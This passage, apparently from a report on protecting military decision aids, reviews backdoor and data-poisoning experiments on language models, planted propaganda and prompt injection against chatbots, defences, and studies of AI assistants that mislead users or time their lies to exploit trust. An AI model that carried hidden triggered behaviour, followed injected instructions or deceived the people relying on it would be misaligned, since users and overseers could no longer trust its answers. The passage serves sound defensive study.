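In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Longer training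 on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent German answers.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with poisoned data that no model had generated. They taught a small image classifier that the digits 0 to 4 were sevens whenever a white patch appeared in one corner, then put the patch on other digits. The classifier called 9.8 percent of those digits sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

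In a test closer to a safety problem, the researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with a prompt that asked the model to pass at any cost. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to general questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating, the rate was 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed close to what it was before this training.

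The researchers' explanation is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. If every training photograph of a tank has a white triangle and the label "truck", the model can't tell whether the label goes with the tank or with the triangle. Clean photographs of tanks without triangles settle the question. Clarke and colleagues expressed this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)]

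Here L is the strength of the backdoor, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned task. Both L and q range from 0 to 1. The constants c and a represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the trigger and to the task, respectively. With the illustrative values c = 1,500 and a = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 percent, while any amount of unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3 percent.

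The formula does not explain all the results. One of the two language models learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Both models were small, and the researchers only tested further training of existing models, using poisoned data they had made themselves. But the experiments show that a common inspection can fail. A headquarters might train a trial model on a new supplier's photographs, find nothing wrong and add the photographs to its archive. The archive could then supply the contrast that the backdoor needs.

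### False articles for language models to repeat

Many aids now summarise reports or search results with a language model, so an opponent can try to influence them by publishing text. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. These articles could reach a model through its training data or a live web search.

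*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models but has not yet shown that they do, because the large open model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text from no later than December 2023.

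That model did reproduce an older article by the Russian broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word when DFRLab supplied the opening. The article appeared in the archive at least 17 times. The close match is good evidence that the text entered the training data, but a model that can complete an article from its opening won't necessarily repeat the claim when someone asks about it. A text's presence in the archive also doesn't guarantee that the model can reproduce it. Another Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages there, and DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. A Chinese network had built its sites so that the archive saved mostly empty pages.

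Manipulating live search is quicker than poisoning training data because, as Miller points out in *AI Manipulation*, an opponent can influence the search without touching the model. A large amount of honest text elsewhere gives little protection. *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, by the blogger dadaam, describes a laboratory study in which five planted texts in a collection of 2.68 million produced the attacker's chosen answer 97 percent of the time. Such systems typically give the language model only the few texts that best match the question. If an aid retrieves five documents and the opponent wrote all five for that question, the model sees nothing else from the collection.

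Estimates of how often public chatbots repeat planted claims vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a response published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5 percent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives later figures, as does NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports figures from a study by the British think tank Demos.

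| Test | Material | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from one sanctioned outlet, 3,000 answers from five models | 16.6% could serve the propaganda |
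| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 state-backed falsehoods, six chatbots | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |

The tests used different claims, models and definitions of failure, so the table doesn't show a trend. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. The Misinformation Review paper criticised NewsGuard's first report for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure questions and counting answers as failures even when they had flagged a claim as disinformation. Google objected that questions like those in NPR's test are rare in normal use. OpenAI said that Demos had tested a retired model, available only to developers. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* added that Demos had asked leading questions and had not shown that Russia built the sites to target AI models. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reported that major AI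 platforms cited propaganda in most answers about international conflicts, but a chatbot can cite a source to reject it.

The dispute over causes matters more for a decision aid than the average rates. The Misinformation Review study found links to Pravda sites in 34 of its 416 answers. Fourteen of those answers came from NewsGuard's prompts and the other 20 from prompts written for the study to match very specific Pravda stories. It concluded that the cause was probably a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, and not deliberate manipulation of the models.

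This is reassuring for ordinary users, because few of them ask such questions, but an intelligence officer asks them every day. Almost no reliable source will have covered which unit reached a particular village last night, so an opponent who publishes a few articles about it may supply everything the aid can find. According to the study, someone can also create a data void artificially. The low average of 5 percent is therefore a poor guide to how an aid will do if it works mainly on obscure subjects.

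### Instructions hidden in documents

Besides misleading an aid with false claims, an opponent can use prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. The model receives the operator's request and the document as one sequence of text. Markers can show where the document begins, but only the model's training keeps it from following instructions inside the document, and that training sometimes fails. A captured supply report might contain a line, too faint for a person to notice, telling any software that reads it to name the west as the main crossing.

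Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that could let hidden instructions extract private data without any action by the user. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications, though Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, notes that there have been few real incidents. Two months earlier, OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

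Developers' own tests now show low failure rates per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77 percent of attacks hidden in outside content. In October OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Sol equivalent to success rates of 0.01 percent for direct attacks and 2.87 percent for hidden ones. The rate for hidden attacks is the relevant one for an aid that reads an opponent's documents.

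The very low rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 is based on attacks that OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, an automated system whose attacks it had also used to train the model. A human opponent may try different attacks. Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help, either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that this had left AI agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one.

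An opponent can also try repeatedly. If each hostile document independently had a 2.87 percent chance of success, there would be a 77 percent chance that at least one of 50 succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, as Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, illustrate. According to figures reproduced by SuperAlign, attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent with 200. Independent attempts would have reached the higher rate after about eight, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. With extra safeguards, the rate over 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding task it was zero, which suggests that an aid's permissions can matter as much as its model.

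Outside testers report worse results. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covered a review of 100 AI agents in commercial use, of which only 11 percent withstood a single hostile document. That figure is a share of products, while OpenAI's is a share of attempts, so both can be right. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services and chose attacks that work, so its benchmark is better evidence that the weakness persists than of how often an ordinary opponent would succeed.

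### What each defence can catch

Provenance records show where each training example or document came from and who has changed it. If a supplier turns out to be hostile, the headquarters can find everything it supplied and retrain the model without that data. But an accurate record of origin doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. GARBO's letter about the North African convoy had a real postmark, but the British had chosen its contents and when it would arrive. A tag that identifies the source could also itself become a trigger if it stays in the text the model learns from. Based on their results, Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising such tags before mixing data from several sources, though they have not tested this. The headquarters can keep the provenance records in a separate file.

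Filtering removes suspicious data before training. It should work well against the gibberish in the 250-document study, which looks strange to a person or a program. DFRLab also recommends it for removing known propaganda sites from web archives. It works badly when the poison looks normal, as the number lists did. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks, and filtering gave only moderate protection while lowering accuracy. *Phantom Transfer* reports that the strongest data defences tested also had little effect.

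A more promising approach examines how each training example affects the model instead of how the example looks. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) estimates how strongly each example influences the model's answers and compares those influences before and after reversing the sentiment of the text. The method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Because it examines a model trained on the whole mixture, it might catch poisoned data that is harmless on its own, but nobody appears to have tried it on the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues found.

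Developers train models to resist prompt injection by ranking their sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes teaching a model to put safety rules and requests from developers and users ahead of text it finds online. The rates above show that this training helps but does not stop every attack. A headquarters can add a firm barrier by limiting what the aid can do after reading an untrusted document, for example by letting it fill in a form but not send messages or open other files. An injected instruction could then make the aid falsify the form but not leak the defence plan. The false supply report could still mislead an aid that separated instructions from content perfectly, because the report need not contain any instruction.

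Tests for backdoors look for inputs that make a model behave unusually. Their success depends on how exact the trigger is. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, a prompt that merely resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the untrained model, so a tester who guessed something close to the trigger might have noticed the difference. Such a test would have missed the more exact triggers in the 250-document study. Testers should run their inputs on the finished aid, not on a trial model trained on one supplier's data.

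### Why a single case reveals so little

An operator who reads one answer doesn't see the training data or what the model would have said without the trigger. The trigger may be an ordinary name or a mark on a vehicle, and it doesn't look suspicious to someone who hasn't seen the poisoned examples.

With planted text, the operator could open the sources, but the summary may give no reason to do so. In Demos's study, 30.9 percent of answers discussed the topic without revealing that the material came from a sanctioned outlet. NPR describes an answer from Meta AI that attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, but a pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating it. The chatbot's warning that it had found no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph, where an officer with ten summaries to read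 before a decision could easily miss it.

Even an answer that later proves wrong is weak evidence of a backdoor. Suppose one aid in 1,000 has a backdoor that always produces a wrong answer in this kind of case, while a sound aid is wrong 5 percent of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance of a backdoor is only about 2 percent by Bayes' rule, so an officer who blamed the fog would usually be right. To check, he would have to remove the trigger from the same photograph and run it through the aid again, but he doesn't know what the trigger is.

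## Why a good track record can mislead

An operator can tell little about manipulation from one answer, so they may look at the aid's record over hundreds of answers. That record is good evidence of how the aid performs on the kinds of cases it contains. But an opponent can change which kinds of cases occur, including when the aid's answers matter most.

### What measured accuracy describes

Suppose the headquarters at the river scores every prediction its aid makes. The enemy has manipulated the inputs in some cases and left them alone in the rest. The aid's overall accuracy is then

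accuracy = (1 − a)r + ab

where a is the share of cases that the enemy manipulates, r is the aid's accuracy on honest inputs and b is its accuracy under attack. Let r be 0.95 and b be 0.10. In the quiet months the enemy manipulates 2 percent of cases, and the aid is right 93.3 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10). On the day of the offensive the enemy manipulates 40 percent, and accuracy falls to 61 percent (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10). The aid itself has not changed, and r and b are the same on both days.

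The first figure cannot be used to predict the second because it depends very little on b and not at all on what the enemy will do next. A much more robust aid, with b at 0.90, would have scored 94.9 percent in the quiet months. Over 500 cases, luck typically moves such a score by about one percentage point, so the headquarters could easily mistake the fragile aid for the robust one. On the day of the offensive, the robust aid would be right 93 percent of the time and the fragile one 61 percent.

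Including the day of the offensive hardly changes the aid's track record. If the aid makes the same number of predictions every day, its accuracy over 364 quiet days and one day of offensive averages 93.2 percent. The 61 percent accuracy on the day of the offensive is also an average, and it includes routine predictions that the enemy has no reason to manipulate. If the enemy has manipulated the evidence about which crossing it will use, the aid has only a 10 percent chance of predicting the crossing correctly.

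### Why an opponent may wait

An opponent that leaves the aid alone for months may be saving its best way of manipulating it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should use a means of surprise, such as a double agent or a cracked code, and when it should save it for a more important event, since each use may reveal it.

Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, adapted this model to secret methods of breaking into computers. They describe a method by two probabilities. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker holds it back. The attacker sees the present stakes, s, and attacks only when they reach a threshold, T. The method is then worth

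V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where G(T) is the average gain from an attack under that rule, and w is the value today of one unit of gain in the next period.

Suppose the enemy at the river has found a paint pattern that the aid misreads. The stakes each week are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, all equally likely. The pattern has a 99 percent chance of lasting another week if unused and a 10 percent chance if used. The enemy values a gain next week at 0.9 times the same gain this week (w = 0.9). Using the pattern every week is worth about 11.5 to the enemy, while waiting for weeks with stakes of 32 is worth about 22. An enemy that waits doesn't use the pattern in five weeks out of six on average, and those weeks add correct predictions to the aid's record.

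Low stealth, high persistence and rare events with very large stakes all favour waiting. When the stakes are constant, as they are for a criminal with stolen credit card details, the best policy is to attack as early and as often as possible. The spammers who tried to mislead Gmail's filter were probably in a similar position. A long record is therefore better evidence about the threat from such opponents than about the threat from an army preparing a single offensive. In the model, the attacker can't choose when the stakes will be high, but an army can choose the date of its own offensive, which gives it even more reason to wait.

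Axelrod and Iliev illustrated the model with real cases, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They inferred its stealth, persistence and stakes after the event, so the case's fit with the model is weak evidence for the model.

An opponent can also use the waiting period to build trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. The other person becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and at some point may gain more by exploiting that reputation than by keeping it. GARBO's British handlers had to find true reports that they could give the Germans without doing too much harm. An opponent who plans to manipulate a decision aid's inputs may not need to do anything to build trust, because the aid earns its reputation from honest inputs.

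### Does a good record make people easier to mislead?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every discussion, and the last discussion was about a question they were unsure of. After four correct pieces of advice, 96 percent of students agreed with a false claim, compared with 71 percent after two correct and two wrong pieces. Those groups contained only 24 and 21 students.

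A later experiment with 420 students was a harder test. In the last discussion, the model had to talk them out of a correct answer they were highly confident in. The table shows how often it succeeded, and how often stating the wrong answer without any argument worked.

| What the student experienced | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with the correct answer revealed each time | 67% | 21% |
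| Discussion, without the correct answers | 38% | 48% |
| Bare statement, with the correct answer revealed each time | 25% | 6% |
| Bare statement, without the correct answers | 19% | 16% |

People were easier to mislead when they could see that the model had a good record. When they weren't shown the correct answers, its record made no reliable difference. Students relied heavily on the model from the start and did so less only when they saw errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin warily and gain trust. An opponent may therefore not need to build trust in an aid whose users seldom learn whether it was right. A label on a map is more like the bare statement than the discussion, so the 67 percent probably overstates the danger from an aid that gives no reasons.

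### Attacks timed by trust

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker that chose when to mislead real people. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the team divided points among its members and the AI according to whose answers it trusted, and scored the points it had placed on correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75 percent of the time. For the last 15, it decided whether to lie using a model of how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it repeated the answer of the team's most accurate member if that person was wrong in that round.

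The researchers tried two models of trust. Attacks guided by a small neural network, trained on data from earlier players, significantly lowered the scores of the 13 teams that faced them. Attacks guided by a simple formula, based on counts of right and wrong answers, had an effect on 12 teams that was too small to rule out chance. Teams learned to distrust the AI, but only after they had lost points. No team played the last 15 rounds without an attack, so tiredness or harder questions may explain part of the fall in scores. The significant difference between the two attackers is better evidence that the choice of when to attack mattered.

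An opponent may instead want people to abandon a good aid. Lu, Li and colleagues designed such an attacker in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*. The attacker used a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between levels of trust that can't be seen but can be inferred from behaviour. The only behaviour it observed was whether the person accepted each recommendation.

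In a simplified example, a trusting operator accepts 90 percent of recommendations, a sceptical one accepts 40 percent, and the attacker initially thinks each type equally likely. If the operator accepts the first three recommendations, Bayes' rule gives a 92 percent chance that the operator is trusting. If the operator rejects the first, the chance is 14 percent. The full model also estimates how trust changes after each task, depending on whether there was an attack and how confident the person was likely to be. The attacker then compares the expected gains from attacking the next task and leaving it alone, looking two tasks ahead. It earns half a point for every recommendation the person rejects and incurs a penalty for every attack.

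Lu and colleagues tested how people react to the timing of attacks, but tested the algorithm only on simulated people. In the human experiment, 225 online workers identified birds in photographs with the help of a model that was normally 96 percent accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model got them wrong. Errors on birds that most people found easy reduced later reliance on the model more than errors on randomly chosen birds, but timing explained only about 2 percent of the variation in reliance. The difference in stated trust was not statistically significant.

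To test the algorithm, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to the workers' choices and used it to simulate 500 people for training. They then ran each strategy on groups of 50 simulated people, who each did 20 tasks. They compared the algorithm with four baselines: never attacking, attacking half the tasks at random, attacking whenever the person was probably confident, and always attacking. When the penalty for attacking was moderate, the algorithm scored higher than all four. When the penalty was low, it did about as well as always attacking, and when the penalty was high, it did about as well as never attacking. The researchers plotted these gains but did not report them as numbers. The simulated people followed the same kind of model that the algorithm used to predict them, which made them easier to predict. The algorithm also beat the baselines on a second simulated population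 with two invented types of user, but the researchers did not test the complete method on real people.

### When visible errors limit an attack

Each error an operator notices reduces their trust in the aid, which an opponent may need for a later attack. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 memory tasks. Wrong advice lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the circumstances, while correct advice raised it by only 1.2 to 1.9. It therefore took roughly two to four correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one. People who began with the right answer lost 5.0 points when wrong advice led them to a wrong final answer, but 3.7 when they ignored it. An opponent could therefore lose less trust by testing an attack on an unimportant case than on one where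 the error did harm.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated the consequences over ten tasks. Their simulated operator followed the aid as long as a running average of its apparent performance stayed above a threshold. The most damaging plan used only two attacks, because further attacks had no effect once the operator began ignoring the aid. The attacker did best by placing one attack at the beginning and one at the end, so that correct answers in between could restore reliance. The simulation shows how trust could limit an attacker, but no people took part and the simulated operator judged the aid after every task, so two attacks is not a reliable estimate for planning.

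This protection depends on people noticing the errors. In a later experiment (Fan, Zhang and Yuan 2026, *When AI Persuades*), 205 people saw a series of AI answers with explanations, most of them written to justify a wrong answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and reported what they had based it on. About two-thirds of the time, they had relied on the explanation. In those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. A run of attacks that people detected lowered their trust in later answers, and a run of honest answers restored it.

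The officer at the river may not learn which crossing the enemy chose until the reserve has moved. Even an officer who sees several errors may not suspect that an enemy caused them. Jones and colleagues told the model to mislead students, then asked the students why it had given wrong advice. The students rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely. An enemy that wants the headquarters to stop using the aid also benefits from visible errors.

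### What an alarm adds

As with the detector for staged images, how often an alarm is correct depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are manipulated. Suppose an alarm catches 70 percent of manipulated cases and also sounds on 10 percent of honest ones. At a 2 percent base rate, 1,000 cases produce 14 hits and 98 false alarms, so only 12.5 percent of the 112 alarms are correct. On the day of the offensive, when the base rate is 40 percent, 82 percent are correct.

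The table combines these figures with the aid's accuracy, on the assumption that among honest cases the alarm is no more likely to sound when the aid is wrong than when it is right, and that the same holds among manipulated cases.

| | Quiet months (a = 2%) | Day of the offensive (a = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarm is real | 12.5% | 82% |
| Chance that the aid is right when the alarm sounds | 84% | 25% |
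| Chance that the aid is right when it does not sound | 94% | 80% |

During the quiet months, an officer who investigates every alarm finds that seven out of eight are false and that the aid is usually right even when the alarm sounds. The officer reasonably gets used to ignoring the alarm, much as the false alarm of spring 1973 made Israeli commanders less receptive to the next warning. On the day of the offensive, this habit leads the officer to accept advice that is wrong three times out of four. The record from the quiet months makes the aid look safer, and the alarm less useful, than they will be under attack.

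### Estimating how often the opponent attacks

All these calculations need a value for a, but undetected attacks don't appear in the record, so confirmed cases give only a minimum. If the headquarters has confirmed ten manipulated cases in 1,000, a was at least 1 percent. If it finds half of all manipulations, a was about 2 percent, and if it finds a tenth, about 10 percent. NATO's count of decoys in Kosovo left a similarly wide range.

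The total number of alarms offers another estimate. Because alarms come from both manipulated and honest cases,

a = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

With 112 alarms in 1,000 cases, this gives (0.112 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 2 percent. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the true false alarm rate is 9 percent instead of 10, a is 3.6 percent, and if it is 11 percent, 0.3 percent. The headquarters can measure this rate on images it knows the opponent has not manipulated, such as photographs of its own vehicles, if they resemble the images from the far bank.

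The hit rate is harder to establish because tests measure it only on manipulations the testers thought of. If the enemy has found a method that the alarm detects 15 percent of the time, the same 112 alarms imply that a is 24 percent. If the alarm is no more likely to sound on manipulated images than on unmanipulated ones, the number of alarms gives no information about a. The calculation therefore supports only a range for a, and the upper end depends on how well an unknown method might evade the alarm.

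The officer also can't tell from past data what the enemy will do tomorrow, so the officer has to consider the enemy's incentives. Axelrod and Iliev say a defender can use their model to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker will strike. The officer would ask what the enemy could gain from a wrong prediction today, whether its method would still work after being used, and whether the method might soon stop working even if unused. An enemy whose paint pattern will stop working after the aid's next update has a reason to use it now, even for a modest gain.

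The answers might support a range of 0 to 5 percent for an ordinary day, which puts the aid's accuracy between 91 and 95 percent. When bridging equipment has gathered and the enemy has most to gain from moving the reserve, the officer might choose 20 to 60 percent, which puts accuracy between 44 and 78 percent. These ranges are judgements, and another officer could reasonably choose different ones. But within the second range, the aid might do worse than a coin toss between the two crossings, which happens once a exceeds 53 percent. Whether to act on such advice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

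Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. The officer should therefore widen the range as the stakes rise, even if the aid has made no recent errors.

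## How operators behave when the data may be false

An officer who has estimated how often the enemy manipulates the aid's inputs still has to decide which advice to reject. Doing this well requires discrimination, the ability to tell manipulated data from honest data. Discrimination is different from suspicion, which is a readiness to treat any data as manipulated. More suspicious officers catch more manipulations even if they are no better at recognising them, because they reject more advice overall, including advice based on honest data.

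Suppose the officer at the river reads 1,000 reports, of which the enemy has altered 100. At first the officer rejects 10 of the altered reports and 18 of the 900 honest ones. After a warning, the officer rejects 25 altered reports and 67 honest ones. The warning has raised the hit rate from 10 to 25 percent, but only 27 percent of the rejected reports are now altered, compared with 36 percent before. A standard measure of discrimination is

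d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The officer scores about 0.77 both before and after the warning, so discrimination has not changed. If the officer had caught the 25 altered reports and still rejected only 18 honest ones, the score would have risen to 1.38.

An experiment can therefore show that operators have become better at telling manipulated data from honest data only if it includes both and counts how often operators accept manipulated data and how often they reject honest data. Some experiments on this subject don't meet these conditions.

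### Warnings of an attack

Daly studied how people use advice from a system that an enemy may have attacked. Forty graduate students and officer cadets played weapons directors aboard an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and directs other aircraft. In a simulator, they defended the airspace around Malta while software recommended how to use their aircraft. They could accept recommendations with a click, several at a time, or direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks.

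After two practice sessions, half the participants read that an enemy had attacked the system and that its recommendations were about 15 percent less effective and reliable. The other half read a similar briefing with no attack. In each half, some participants had a low workload and others had about 2.5 times as much to do, with more aircraft to direct and more attackers to stop.

| Workload | Briefing | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
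|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No attack | 4.7 | 82% |
| Low | Attack | 3.5 | 42% |
| High | No attack | 4.9 | 84% |
| High | Attack | 3.4 | 62% |

The participants who read about the attack received no worse recommendations than the others. Daly had wanted to manipulate information during the exercise, but the computers were not powerful enough. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can make people reject unaltered advice, but not whether warned people would have recognized bad advice. The simulator kept a score of the losses on each side, but Daly did not use it in the analysis, so it is also unclear which group made better decisions.

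The two warned groups reported about the same trust in the aid, yet the busier group accepted many more recommendations. Daly suggested that busy participants lost track of the situation and fell back on the aid. They may also have been making a sensible choice. Suppose the officer at the river can check ten predictions an hour, and a suspect aid is right 75 percent of the time. The officer can check all the predictions if there are ten, but if there are 25, the officer must accept the other 15 or leave them unanswered, and accepting them gives about 11 correct decisions. The officer then relies on the aid more without trusting it more. An enemy could exploit this by flooding the headquarters with decoys while manipulating the few inputs that matter.

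The evidence that workload changes the effect of a warning is weaker than the table suggests. Daly compared the groups in pairs and found a significant difference between the two warned groups. But the claim that a warning matters less under a high workload depends on whether the 41-point drop under a low workload differs significantly from the 22-point drop under a high one. It does not quite do so at the usual 0.05 level (p is about 0.055, calculated from Daly's figures). Individuals also varied widely. Among warned participants with a low workload, one accepted no recommendations and others accepted 66 percent.

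Daly, who published the experiment with David Biros and Gregg Gunsch in 2004, noted that the fall in trust contradicted the earlier thesis by Fields. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) had also tested whether the supposed cause of a failure affects trust and use, and found some support for its theory. None of Daly's participants had worked as a weapons director, and the briefing may have hinted at how the experimenter expected them to behave.

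To find out whether a warning helps, researchers need to give it both with and without an attack. Gontar, Homans and colleagues did this with 22 pilots in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (2018). The pilots, who had between 140 and 23,000 flight hours, flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand and had to turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For half of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round when they were still 8 nautical miles away, as if they had already flown over it.

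Each pilot flew the approach once without a warning and once after the air traffic controller said the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack". The researchers deliberately kept the warning vague, and the controller allowed no further radio contact. The flight paths of 21 pilots were usable.

| Beacon signal | Turned too early, no warning | Turned too early, warning | Workload, no warning (0 to 100) | Workload, warning (0 to 100) |
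|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 49 | 42 |
| Genuine | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 24 | 37 |

Six of the 21 pilots failed with the warning and six failed without it. With the warning, three fewer pilots failed when the signal was false and three more failed when it was genuine. Taken at face value, these counts imply that such a warning reduces failures only when at least 48 percent of the warned flights are under attack. The numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate, and the warning's effect on failures was not statistically significant whether the signal was false or genuine.

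The eye-tracking results suggest one way a false warning can do harm. When the signal was genuine, unwarned pilots spent about 60 percent of their viewing time on the basic instruments for speed, height and attitude. Warned pilots spent 39 percent, probably because they were checking other instruments for signs of an attack. A single false warning did not significantly lower their trust in the aircraft's systems, which the researchers measured with the questionnaire from the Buffalo project. Gontar and colleagues expected trust to fall if false warnings became frequent.

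By chance, the pilots with the false signal averaged about 6,100 flight hours and the others about 950. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to explain why the pilots with the false signal failed more often. Comparing warned and unwarned flights is fairer because each pilot flew both.

### Training people to look for altered data

*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) describes a field experiment on decision makers whose computer records contained manipulated data. The experiment compared several ways of alerting them to that possibility. Traditional classroom training had no effect. Warnings that the data might be of poor quality led people to find more of the errors. Warnings combined with just-in-time training, given shortly before people needed it, increased detection but also produced more false alarms.

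The best detectors found only 25 percent of the manipulated data. The officer in the opening example reached the same rate by rejecting more reports, including honest ones, without any gain in discrimination. The higher detection rate in the experiment may have a similar explanation, at least in part, because false alarms rose there too. Warnings without training increased detection with no reported rise in false alarms, so they are the better evidence that an intervention can improve discrimination.

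Timing may explain why the classroom training failed. Someone who learns in March that records can be false may not think of it in June, when an odd figure looks like an innocent mistake. The experiment does not establish this, because the warning and the training also differed in content. It does show that completing a course is poor evidence that staff will notice altered data.

Even with a 25 percent detection rate, a headquarters is at serious risk when one false record could determine where it sends its reserve. If three officers each had an independent 25 percent chance of noticing that record, there would be a 42 percent chance that all three missed it. The real chance would be higher, because a skilful forgery is likely to fool all three for the same reason.

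### When the attack comes without a warning

If an opponent can send false data without triggering an alarm, the operator has to notice that something is wrong. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna. On three short flights, scripts falsified distances, headings or speeds on the cockpit display. On the first flight, the false data pointed to the wrong one of two airports at Fort Myers. A map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's true position, because the researchers could not falsify the map.

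Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, pilots with a private licence 47 seconds and the most advanced group 42 seconds. Pilots who paid more attention to the main flight display took slightly longer to notice the problem. Experience was also associated with how well the pilots coped, and experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure. But all 30 pilots appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed.

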